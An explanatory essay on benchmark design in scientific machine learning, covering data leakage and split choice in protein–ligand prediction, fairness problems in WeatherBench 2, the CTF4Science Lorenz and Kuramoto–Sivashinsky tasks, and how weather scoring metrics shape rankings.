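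Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every training complex with every CASF complex. They removed a training complex if it met all three of these conditions for any test complex:

$$\text{TM} > 0.8, \qquad T + (1 - d) > 0.8, \qquad |\Delta \text{p}K| \le 1$$

TM measures the similarity of the two proteins' shapes from 0 to 1. $T$ is the Tanimoto similarity of the ligands, and $d$ is the typical distance between their atoms, in ångströms, once the proteins are superimposed. p$K$ is the binding strength on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. The second condition lets a close match in position make up for a chemical difference. For example, two ligands with $T$ = 0.6 score 1.1 and count as near-duplicates if they lie 0.5 Å apart, but at 1 Å apart they score only 0.6 and do not count.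 A separate rule removed any training complex with nearly the same ligand and a similar binding strength, regardless of the protein.

By these rules, 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in the training data. Removing the matches shrank the training set by only 4%. Graber and colleagues then removed another 7.8% to thin the clusters of near-duplicates within the training set, and named the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

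They wanted to retrain the leading models on it, but most lacked public training code or depended on unavailable data. They retrained two, Pafnucy and GenScore, and added a neural network of their own, GEMS. They also tested a look-up method that involves no training and averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes.

| Method | RMSE on CASF-2016, trained on original PDBbind | RMSE on CASF-2016, trained on CleanSplit |
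|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Average of five most similar complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 in binding strength to a factor of about 30. GenScore's performance fell by less and ended at 1.36. With the original data, the version of GEMS that received no information about the protein beat several published models that use both the protein and the ligand, so a model could score well on CASF without learning anything about how the two interact.

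The filter probably exaggerates the drop in scores, because it removes a look-alike only when its binding strength is close to the test answer. The look-alikes that remain are the misleading ones, so a model that relies on resemblance will do worse on CleanSplit than it would if the filter had ignored binding strength. Graber and colleagues kept these look-alikes on purpose, because cases where a small change has a large effect are instructive. GEMS also had an advantage over the other two models, because its developers redesigned it after an early version scored much worse on the cleaned data.

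A second test, on the 144 of 285 CASF complexes with no close match in the original training data, largely avoids the problem with the filter. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.48 when trained on the original data and 1.37 when trained on CleanSplit, even though CleanSplit is about 12% smaller. Redundant training data therefore seems to have made the model worse as well as inflating its score. Results on an earlier clean-up, *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), also suggest that scores were inflated. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that several published models lose 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation when tested on that version.

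### Structures released after a training cutoff

AlphaFold 3 and other co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and its ligand. Developers train them on structures released up to a cutoff date in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, and often test them on structures released later. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much those later structures differ from the training structures.

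The benchmark contains 2,600 high-resolution protein-ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. It pairs each complex with its closest match in the training data. The similarity score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by the overlap of their ligands in shape and chemical features. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a similar ligand sits in a similar position in a similar pocket. A prediction succeeds if the ligand is within 2 Å of its true position and its contacts with the protein are accurate.

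All four models did much better on complexes that resembled their training data. About 75% of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity, although every complex was released after the cutoff. In PoseBusters, another popular test set, 87% did. The cutoff kept the test structures out of training but did not exclude similar ones. A gap in time weakens the link between training and test sets in weather data, but a molecule made ten years after the cutoff can still be a near-copy of one made before it.

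Average scores can hide poor performance on unfamiliar complexes. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces the co-folding model Pearl, reports success on 85% of Runs N' Poses for Pearl and 74% for AlphaFold 3, taking the best of five attempts. For the least familiar complexes, those with similarity below 20, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports 29% for AlphaFold 3 and 21% for Protenix, taking each model's most confident attempt. Because the scoring rules differ, familiarity does not account for the whole gap between AlphaFold 3's two scores. The least familiar group also has little effect on the average. It contains only 76 of the 2,073 complexes in a public version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, so a model could fail on all of them and lose less than four percentage points.

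Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes are harder. They ran a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a fixed protein using approximate physics, with the correct protein structure and pocket location as inputs. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the ligands in unfamiliar complexes are no harder to place. The shape of the pocket could still be harder to predict, since the program was given it. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex. Where similarity was high, this worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

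Training on newer data did not remove the weakness. Boltz-2's training data runs to June 2023 and includes more than 25,000 additional archive entries. More of the later test complexes therefore resembled its training data, but Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 on those that still did not. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which describes a separate benchmark called PoseBench, also reports that co-folding models do poorly on new binding positions.

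### Three classes of leakage

Near-duplicates are one of many ways that test information reaches a model. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts these ways into three classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| The training and test sets are not cleanly separated | A study of civil war prediction filled in missing values using the training and test data together |
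| The model uses inputs it should not have | Another civil war study included variables that stood in for the outcome itself |
| The test set does not come from the distribution of interest | In a review of satellite imaging, all 17 papers had test data that were not independent of the training data |

Exact duplicates belong to the first class and near-duplicates to the third. Correcting these errors can overturn a paper's main finding. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the civil war studies, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

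Their 2023 paper listed 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The latest table on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, lists 30 fields and 648 papers. One review of legal prediction, which examined 171 papers, accounts for 156 of the 648. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers suggest that the total is a vast underestimate. That seems right, because the count grows only when somebody audits a field. The total also cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is across science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

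### How hard a split should be

The third class also includes the opposite mistake, since a test set much harder than real use does not come from the distribution of interest either. Chemists often work on compounds similar to known ones. A team improving a drug candidate may make several hundred variants of one molecule and want to predict which to make next. A split that removes all similar molecules from the training set does not measure how well a model would do that. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) credits Robert Sheridan with showing early on that such splits give overly pessimistic estimates, while splits by date give estimates closest to performance in later use. It adds that most public datasets lack the dates.

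*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-2 and a conventional docking program on unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Up to 326 of the group's earlier molecules for the same target were public before the models' training cutoffs, as is typical partway through a drug project. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the new ligands within 2 Å of the true position, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for the docking program. A chemist who had judged AlphaFold 3 by its 29% success rate on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses would have badly underestimated its value in this project.

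Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful link between accuracy and how closely a ligand resembled earlier ones. Runs N' Poses did find a link between accuracy and similarity, but it measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas the Runs N' Poses score takes into account the pocket and the ligand's position in it. All 489 ligands in the Kim study bind in one pocket, which may have appeared many times in the models' training data, and ligands with different chemical structures can sit in it the same way. The models did badly when the protein itself changed shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases of one rare change in the pocket's shape and none of 20 cases of another.

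At the other extreme, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, designed a deliberately severe split for six drug-property datasets. The test set contains the groups of molecules whose physical and chemical properties are most remote and most isolated. The median increase in error over a scaffold split of the same size was 87%. For predicting which molecules cross from the blood into the brain, a simple neural network's AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) fell from 0.88 to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A graph network did better, at 0.66.

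These results are useful warnings about what can go wrong far from the training data, but they are poor forecasts of performance in any particular project. The severe split also changed the proportion of molecules that cross into the brain, from 86% in the training set to only 48% in the test set. How difficult a split is relative to others depends on the property being predicted. DataSAIL, another splitting method designed to reduce leakage, was harder than the new split for predicting absorption in the gut but slightly easier than the scaffold split for predicting binding to blood proteins.

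The objection is a good reason not to use one severe split as the only score, but it does not justify a random split. Even a team that just makes variants of a known molecule can learn only from earlier variants, whereas a random split also lets the model train on later ones. Some projects also go far from known compounds. Guo and colleagues justify their UMAP split by arguing that commercial libraries of millions of molecules are much more varied than typical training data.

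### Choosing a split and reporting the score

A benchmark builder should name the intended use before seeing any scores. *Dataset splits*, in the documentation for the software package scikit-fingerprints, makes a basic distinction between testing on data similar to the training set and testing on data known to differ from it. In drug discovery, it helps to describe the intended use more specifically.

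| Intended use | Split that resembles it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next variants in a running project | Date cutoff within the project |
| Finding new kinds of ligand for a well-studied protein | Hold out clusters of ligands, keep the protein |
| Screening a large, varied library | Hold out clusters about as remote as the library |
| Starting work on an unfamiliar protein | Hold out whole protein families |

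In blind drug-discovery challenges, entrants predict measurements that the organisers have not yet released. These challenges come closest to real drug discovery because nobody has to simulate its conditions.

Whatever the split is called, the builder next measures how similar the test set is to the training set by finding the most similar training case for each test case and recording the similarity. Repeating this for a sample of the molecules that users care about shows whether the test is too easy or too hard for them. The measure has to suit the task. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a common rule, which treats proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequence matches, misses many pairs with the same pocket and way of binding.

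Finally, the benchmark should report the score at each level of similarity. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) does this for predictions of binding strength, grouping complexes by the number of PDBbind structures in their protein family. For Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model, the correlation with measured binding strength was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with only one. A random forest that never trained on the family being tested showed no such rise. In families with five structures or fewer, the random forest did slightly better than Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.32. *MIRAGE* cautions that the number of structures is only a proxy for what was in a model's training data, and that well-studied families may be easier for other reasons.

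A breakdown like this lets readers work out a score for their own mix of cases. If $s_b$ is the success rate at similarity level $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of a user's cases at that level, the expected success rate is

$$\sum_b w_b\, s_b$$

Teams can estimate how well a model will do on their own cases if they know its success rate at each level of familiarity, but not from a single average. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of unfamiliar cases, 60% of intermediate ones and 90% of familiar ones. A team whose cases are 10% unfamiliar, 30% intermediate and 60% familiar can expect 75% success, while a team whose cases are 60% unfamiliar, 30% intermediate and 10% familiar can expect 45%.

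The size of the smallest group limits how reliable the estimate can be. With 76 complexes, a success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and more if some of them resemble one another. Unfamiliar cases are scarce in every archive, so benchmark builders who want a reliable score for them have to collect them deliberately.

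## What the standard task fixes and what it leaves to the entrant

After choosing the data split, benchmark builders have to decide what entrants may vary. An architecture benchmark gives every model the same inputs, training data and computing budget, so that only the network's design can explain a difference in scores. A system benchmark fixes the prediction target and the scoring method, and leaves everything else to entrants.

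*WeatherBench 2* is a system benchmark. It specifies the target variables, the test dates and the scoring, but not the inputs, the grid or the training method. Its developers argue that those choices matter as much as the network, and that leaving them open encourages faster progress. They accept that this makes architectures harder to compare.

### Why the weather leaderboard cannot rank architectures

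The systems that *WeatherBench 2* compares differ in almost everything. The GPUs and TPUs listed are specialised processors from several generations, so the last column is only a rough guide to computing effort.

| System | Grid spacing | Vertical levels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's graph network | 1° | 13 | 5.5 days on 1 GPU |
| FuXi | 0.25° | 13 | About 8 days on 8 GPUs |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | 13 | 16 days on 192 GPUs |
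| GraphCast | 0.25° | 37 | 4 weeks on 32 TPUs |
| NeuralGCM | 0.7° | 32 | 3 weeks on 256 TPUs |

GraphCast and Keisler's model are graph networks with a similar structure, but GraphCast works on 16 times as many grid points and nearly three times as many levels, and its training took about 160 times as many processor-days. The main architectural change in GraphCast is that it passes information over several nested meshes instead of one. If GraphCast scores better, the leaderboard can't show how much of the gain came from that change.

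The length of the forecast step causes a similar problem. Pangu-Weather has four networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and it combines them to reach the required time in the fewest steps. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, compared with 28 for GraphCast, which uses six-hour steps. Fewer steps probably mean less accumulated error, but any other architecture could use the same approach.

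A forecasting centre choosing which system to run can use these scores directly. A researcher who wants to know whether transformers (the type of network Pangu-Weather uses) beat graph networks needs a controlled experiment, such as the one in *OneForecast*, which retrained four rival designs.

### Observations from after the forecast starts

Comparing whole systems is still unfair if some start with information a real forecaster could not have. Every forecast needs initial conditions, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at the start time. Weather centres produce this estimate by correcting an earlier short forecast with observations from a window around the start time. ERA5 uses 12-hour windows, while ECMWF's operational system uses observations from up to three hours before and after the start time.

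| Start time (UTC) | ERA5 window | Latest observation in ERA5 | Latest observation in the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 9 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
| 06:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 3 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
| 12:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 9 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
| 18:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 3 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |

*WeatherBench 2* starts its forecasts at 00:00 and 12:00, when ERA5 uses observations from furthest ahead in time. ECMWF issues its midnight forecast between about 05:45 and 07:00. A learned model that starts from ERA5 at midnight can therefore benefit from observations made after ECMWF has issued the competing physical forecast.

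GraphCast's developers measured the effect of the starting data by comparing start times. Forecasts started from ERA5 at 00:00 and 12:00 were more accurate than those started at 06:00 and 18:00, with RMSE differing by up to 5%. If a learned model beats the operational forecast by less than that, its starting data could explain the whole lead.

Moving the test to 06:00 and 18:00 would remove the difference in look-ahead, but ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts from those times run for only 3.75 days instead of ten, and the analyses they start from go through fewer rounds of correction. Two of the benchmark's main physical references and most earlier results for learned models exist only for 00:00 and 12:00.

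The windows also affect how error changes with lead time. When *WeatherBench 2* plots errors every six hours relative to the physical forecast, the learned models' curves zigzag. Between 00:00 and 06:00, the atmosphere in ERA5 evolves within a single window, so a model only has to imitate the physical model inside ERA5. A new window begins between 06:00 and 12:00, so the model also has to predict the correction that new observations will bring. GraphCast's paper scored forecasts every 12 hours, which hides the pattern.

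### Different reference answers for different models

Google Research, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, scores operational models against ECMWF's operational analysis and all other models against ERA5. If every model were scored against ERA5, a physical forecast would start with an error because its initial state differs from ERA5's, while a learned model that starts from ERA5 would have no initial error.

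This advantage is easy to calculate. Let $e_f$ be the forecast's error relative to the real atmosphere and $e_r$ the reference's error, both averaging zero. The benchmark measures only the difference between forecast and reference, which has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_f - e_r) = \mathrm{Var}(e_f) + \mathrm{Var}(e_r) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_f, e_r)$$

Suppose the forecast's typical error is 1 °C and the reference's is 0.5 °C. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the measured error is √1.25 ≈ 1.12 °C. If their correlation is 0.8, the measured error falls to √0.45 ≈ 0.67 °C, although the forecast is no better. Forecasts share errors with the analysis they start from, so letting each system use its own analysis as the reference lowers the measured error of both systems somewhat.

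The drawback is that the two groups no longer share a reference. In *WeatherBench 2*, the choice of reference matters most in the first days of a forecast. For temperature two metres above the ground, however, the effect persists, probably because one analysis is consistently warmer or colder than the other.

ECMWF has produced a set of forecasts that avoids both the look-ahead and the mismatch in references. These "ERA5 forecasts" start from ERA5 and use the version of the physical model that produced ERA5, on the same quarter-degree grid as many learned models. A learned model that also starts from ERA5 has the same initial information and the same reference, so the comparison is like for like. But the physical model dates from 2016 and is coarser than the one in operation in 2020. A learned model that beats it makes better use of the same starting state, but might still lose to the best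 physical forecast available.

Starting the learned models from operational data tests that second claim more directly. ECMWF researchers did this with Pangu-Weather without retraining it, and *WeatherBench 2* includes the result along with an operational version of GraphCast, which had some further training on operational data. Both models' scores were very similar to those of the versions started from ERA5, so look-ahead can't account for most of their success against the physical forecast. It could still change the result of a close comparison, and a new model might lose more accuracy when started from operational data, so a benchmark should list the two kinds of run separately.

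### Grid, terrain and rain

The forecasts use different grids, from 0.1° for ECMWF's physical model to more than 1° for some learned models. Before scoring, *WeatherBench 2* averages every forecast and reference onto a 1.5° grid, the standard resolution for such tests at ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization. Each 1.5° cell is about 170 km wide at the equator and combines 36 cells of a 0.25° grid.

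Averaging forecasts to a 170 km grid keeps coarse models from being penalized for detail they weren't designed to predict. Absolute errors depend on the resolution, but the relative differences between models stay consistent across the resolutions tested. A finer grid can still be useful, because much of the damage in a storm happens on scales that a 170 km average removes. For Hurricane Laura in 2020, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted a reasonable track but underestimated the storm's strength. A user who cares about peak winds needs a test on a finer grid.

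The scoring must also handle places where a variable does not exist. The 850-hectopascal pressure level, for example, lies below ground in high mountains, where ERA5 fills in artificial values. *WeatherBench 2* gives a location less weight the more often the level is below ground there in the historical record. If the forecast's own pressure determined which points count, a model trained on that score could learn to shift its pressure forecast to avoid difficult points.

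ERA5 is a good reference for large-scale pressure patterns and for temperature and wind well above the ground. It is less reliable near the surface, where observations are uneven and small-scale processes matter. It is least reliable for rain. It does not directly take in measurements such as rain radar, and it often disagrees with rain gauges. The developers describe their rain scores as a placeholder for better data. Weather stations provide an independent check, but they are sparse in many regions, and a single station may not represent a whole grid cell.

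Rain is also the exception to the rule on references. The operational analysis contains no rainfall totals, so the benchmark scores every model's rain forecasts, including the physical model's, against ERA5. This should favour learned models trained on ERA5, but ECMWF's high-resolution forecast scored best in the original comparison, on a measure that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy. Its top ranking is more convincing given that disadvantage, but the size of the error relative to real rain remains unknown.

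### A benchmark with twelve small tasks

Weather forecasting has one large task that entrants approach with very different resources. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) instead sets many small tasks on simulated data that a laptop can handle. A referee scores the predictions against answers that entrants cannot see.

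The data come from two chaotic systems. The Lorenz system, a standard test case from 1963, follows three numbers through time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = rx - xz - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - bz$$

The basic version uses $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and $r = 28$. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a quantity $u$ that varies along a line as well as in time, and the benchmark records it at 1,024 points:

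$$u_t + u u_x + u_{xx} + \mu u_{xxxx} = 0$$

The subscripts denote rates of change in time and space. Both systems have the same twelve scores, E1 to E12.

| Challenge | What the entrant receives | What the entrant predicts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 10,000 clean time steps | The next 1,000 steps | E1 short-term, E2 long-term |
| Noise | 10,000 steps with medium noise, and 10,000 with high noise | The clean version of each series, and its next 1,000 steps | E3 and E5 for cleaning, E4 and E6 for long-term forecasts |
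| Scarce data | 100 clean steps, and 100 noisy ones | The next 1,000 steps of each | E7 and E9 short-term, E8 and E10 long-term |
| Unseen parameters | Three long series with different, undisclosed parameters, plus 100 steps from a new system | The next 1,000 steps of the new system | E11 for a parameter within the training range, E12 for one outside it |

For short-term forecasts and noise removal, with $Y$ as the true values and $\hat{Y}$ as the prediction, the score is

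$$E = 100\left(1 - \frac{\lVert Y - \hat{Y} \rVert}{\lVert Y \rVert}\right)$$

The bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting zero everywhere scores 0 because the numerator then equals the denominator. Short-term scores use only the first steps of the forecast (the first 20 in the Lorenz competition). A missing result or a score below −100 counts as −100. The overall score is the unweighted average of all twelve scores.

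No method can follow a chaotic system for 1,000 steps, so the long-term scores compare statistics instead. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky score compares how the variation divides among long and short waves, and the Lorenz score compares 41-bin histograms of $x$, $y$ and $z$ over the last 500 steps.

The change of measure alters what a score of zero means. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, predicting zero still scores 0 on every task. On Lorenz, the same prediction puts all 500 values into one bin of each histogram. If a share $p$ of the true values falls in that bin, the score is $100(2p - 1)$. The published long-term scores for this prediction are about −93, which implies that the bin holds only about 3% of the true values. This prediction's average over all twelve scores is −39.

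A constant prediction can also look quite good. Always predicting the average scores 51.7 on the clean short-term Lorenz forecast, largely because $z$ stays well above zero. Optimised dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear model to the series, scores 52.1, which is about half of a perfect score but only 0.4 points better than the constant. Wyder and colleagues therefore use the average as the reference for Lorenz and zero for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

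### Leading results and their spread

Wyder and colleagues tested about a dozen methods on each system. They gave every method the same data and up to eight hours of tuning per task on one GPU, so their results come much closer to comparing architectures than the weather leaderboard does. After tuning, they trained and scored each method five times, with different random starting values where the method uses them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs for the top three methods on each system.

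| System and method | Average | Short-term, clean (E1) | Long-term, clean (E2) | Long-term, high noise (E6) | Parameter outside range (E12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz: LSTM | 64.5 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 52.4 ± 12.3 | 72.1 ± 3.5 | 60.1 ± 0.0 |
| Lorenz: DeepONet | 57.8 | 99.1 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 40.5 | 14.4 ± 43.1 | 76.7 ± 14.0 |
| Lorenz: reservoir | 54.9 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 56.7 ± 10.0 | 19.0 ± 47.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
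| Lorenz: predict the average | −4.7 | 51.7 | −91.2 | −91.3 | 60.9 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: reservoir | 18.9 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 88.8 ± 0.8 | −2.6 ± 13.5 | 40.1 ± 3.9 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: LSTM | 15.6 | 95.2 ± 0.6 | −1.9 ± 14.1 | −27.5 ± 35.6 | −40.3 ± 0.0 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: ODE-LSTM | 11.9 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 50.8 | −47.0 ± 54.7 | −12.8 ± 24.7 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: predict zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

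An LSTM is a neural network with a memory that it updates at each step, and an ODE-LSTM adds a differential equation for that memory. DeepONet learns to map one function to another. A reservoir computer feeds the data through a fixed random network and fits only the final layer.

Average scores obscure large differences between tasks. The reservoir computer forecasts the Lorenz system almost perfectly at a parameter outside its training range, while the LSTM, which has the best overall score, does no better on that task than a constant prediction. Performance on one system is also a poor predictor of performance on the other. SpaceTime, a model for long sequences, came sixth on Lorenz and last on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, where only five of the twelve methods beat predicting zero. Six general-purpose forecasting models, pretrained on other data and applied without further training, all had average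 scores below zero on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

The published tables give every average a standard deviation of 0.00, which cannot describe the variation between runs when individual scores vary by 40 points or more. If the twelve scores vary independently, the average from one complete set of Lorenz runs has a standard deviation of roughly 3 points for the LSTM, 5 for DeepONet and 7 for the reservoir computer. With five runs each, the LSTM's lead on Lorenz is probably real, but second and third place are too close to separate, as are the top two on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. These estimates leave out the variation from testing on a different stretch of each series.

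### What entrants did with the Lorenz task

The framework's first public competition left entrants a lot of freedom. AI-DEEDS, a workshop on AI and energy systems, ran it on the competition site Kaggle from March to May 2026, using Lorenz data. Entrants knew which equations had produced the data, could fit them directly, and could use a different method for every score.

In *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge*, Lu (2026) raised the score from 61.00, obtained with a reservoir-type network, to 83.86 by fitting the Lorenz equations to the data and running them forward for the first 20 steps, and by removing noise with a neural network trained on simulated Lorenz series. Before Lu used that network, a smoothing filter from 1964 had beaten Lu's transformer.

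The long-term score ignores the order of the values and treats $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. On several tasks, Lu therefore replaced the forecast of the last 500 steps with shuffled quantiles. Lu simulated a large library of Lorenz data, took 500 evenly spaced quantiles of each variable, and shuffled each list independently. The resulting rows combine values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that may never occur together, in an order that no Lorenz system would follow.

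A faithful simulation can score worse than this shuffled list because, over only 500 steps, two stretches of the same chaotic system have different histograms by chance, whereas quantiles from a large library lie close to the long-run distribution. *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark* (Li, 2026) reports a related problem. Li fitted the equations very accurately to the clean series, but using them for the whole forecast lowered the overall score to 77.42. Using them for only the first 20 steps raised it to 79.58. Li's final entry scored 79.63, compared with 56.55 for the best of Li's early neural networks.

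Both entrants are open about their methods, and Lu calls the shuffled values an appropriate response to the objective. That is fair, since the task never required a single continuous forecast. But the leaderboard score then measures skill at assembling a submission, so a scientist looking for a model that behaves like the Lorenz system should not use it to choose one. The organisers could fix most of this problem by requiring one model to produce each complete forecast, and by comparing how $x$, $y$ and $z$ vary together and from step to step. Wyder and colleagues plan to have entrants declare what prior knowledge each entry may use, which would separate entries that fit the known equations from those that learn only from data.

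### Extensions, and two collections of simulations

The competition that Wyder and colleagues announced in 2025 was to use real sea-surface temperatures, but it does not appear to have run. The project's documentation, CTF for Science's *Datasets*, lists the temperature data, which have 90,601 points per time step. Only the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data have official versions with the answers withheld.

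Other extensions cover new fields. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) applies the approach to earthquake waves, and *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nuclear reactors. The reactor benchmark adds a task in which the model must reconstruct the full state of the core from a few measurements of one quantity, because in many advanced designs extreme conditions make it nearly impossible to place sensors inside the core. On the standard forecasting and noise tasks for a simulated molten-salt reactor, only one family of methods beat repeating the last observed value. For a related competition in 2026, CTF for Science planned a final round in which the organisers would rerun the top entries on their own hardware, with reactor parameters that entrants had not seen. Such a round tests whether a method works on a new case, and tuning for that is harder than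 tuning a single file of predictions.

PDEBench and The Well supply shared physics simulations, so everyone can train on the same data. They provide far more data than the tasks of Wyder and colleagues, who admit that their tasks are too small for large models to perform at their best. But as Price and colleagues point out, researchers using either collection may report their own scores.

Entrants who report their own scores can easily choose a lucky run. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five runs beats the mean by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. For the LSTM's long-term forecast of the clean Lorenz series, that would add about 14 points to a score of 52. The shared simulations are still the better choice for developing a large model if its builders report every run or have someone else do the final scoring.

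### What a task statement should specify

- The variables, grid and number of past time steps that a model may receive, and the latest observation that may influence its starting state
- The archives and years allowed for training, and whether entrants may add simulated data or start from a pretrained model
- Whether entrants may use the governing equations, if they are known
- The variables, start times and lead times to predict, and whether one model must produce the whole forecast
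- The reference answers for each variable, their known errors, and any entrants scored against a different reference
- The grid on which scoring takes place, the method of averaging onto it, and the treatment of places where a variable does not exist
- The limit on computing and tuning, if the benchmark is meant to compare architectures
- The number of training runs, and whether the score is their mean, their best or a single run chosen in advance
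- The penalty for a missing result, and the weight of each task in the overall score
- The number of submissions allowed, and who runs the final test

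## How the choice of metric decides the ranking

The shuffled forecasts in the Lorenz competition scored well because the long-term metric compared histograms, which don't depend on the order of the values. Every metric leaves something out, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same forecasts in opposite ways.

### The standard weather metrics

Weather centres score forecasts on a grid of latitudes and longitudes, whose cells get narrower towards the poles. An unweighted average would count the Arctic far too heavily, so *WeatherBench 2* weights each row of cells by area. For row $i$ of $I$, with southern edge $\theta_i^{l}$ and northern edge $\theta_i^{u}$, the weight is

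$$w(i) = \frac{\sin\theta_i^{u} - \sin\theta_i^{l}}{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{k}\left(\sin\theta_k^{u} - \sin\theta_k^{l}\right)}$$

A cell at 60° north counts about half as much as one at the equator. With $f$ for the forecast and $o$ for the reference answer, over $T$ forecasts, $I$ rows and $J$ columns, the latitude-weighted RMSE is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t,i,j} w(i)\,(f_{t,i,j} - o_{t,i,j})^2}$$

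RMSE rewards avoiding large errors, since one error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) first subtracts the climatology $c$ from both fields, so that $f' = f - c$ and $o' = o - c$:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\sum_{i,j} w(i)\, f'\, o'}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} w(i)\, f'^2\ \sum_{i,j} w(i)\, o'^2}}$$

The anomaly correlation coefficient is high when a forecast puts unusually warm and cold areas, or highs and lows, in the right places. Their strength matters much less, because halving every predicted departure from climatology leaves the score unchanged. ECMWF considers a forecast that scores below 0.6 no longer useful for placing large weather systems.

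The other two metrics apply to an ensemble, a set of $M$ forecasts started from slightly different initial conditions. At one place and time, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} |f_m - o| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m,n} |f_m - f_n|$$

The first term of the CRPS is the ensemble members' average absolute error, and the second lowers the score as the members spread out. Lower scores are better, so the CRPS rewards a distribution that is centred in the right place and as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge allows. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

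The spread-skill ratio compares the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean, $\bar f$:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t,i,j} w(i)\,\mathrm{var}_m(f_{t,i,j,m})}}{\text{RMSE}(\bar f)}$$

The spread-skill ratio measures how well an ensemble's spread matches its forecast error. A value below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident. The ratio depends little on accuracy, since an ensemble drawn at random from the weather of past years would also score close to 1. The global ratio can also be 1 when the ensemble has too much spread in the tropics and too little elsewhere.

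### Why squared error favours a blurred forecast

Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit one of two neighbouring cells, each equally likely. A sharp forecast puts the whole storm in one cell, (10, 0). Half the time it has no error. The other half it is wrong by 10 in both cells, for a total squared error of 200, so its expected squared error is 100. The average of the two outcomes, (5, 5), is always wrong by 5 in both cells, for a total squared error of 50.

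| Forecast | Expected squared error, both cells together | Expected CRPS per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp guess (10, 0) | 100 | 5 |
| Average (5, 5) | 50 | 5 |
| Probability of 50% for 10 and 50% for 0, in each cell | – | 2.5 |

The average forecast has half the squared error of the other single-valued forecast, although it never predicts a storm and describes weather that cannot happen. Both single-valued forecasts have a CRPS of 5. The probability forecast has an average member error of 5, and two independent draws from it differ by 5 on average, so its CRPS is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5.

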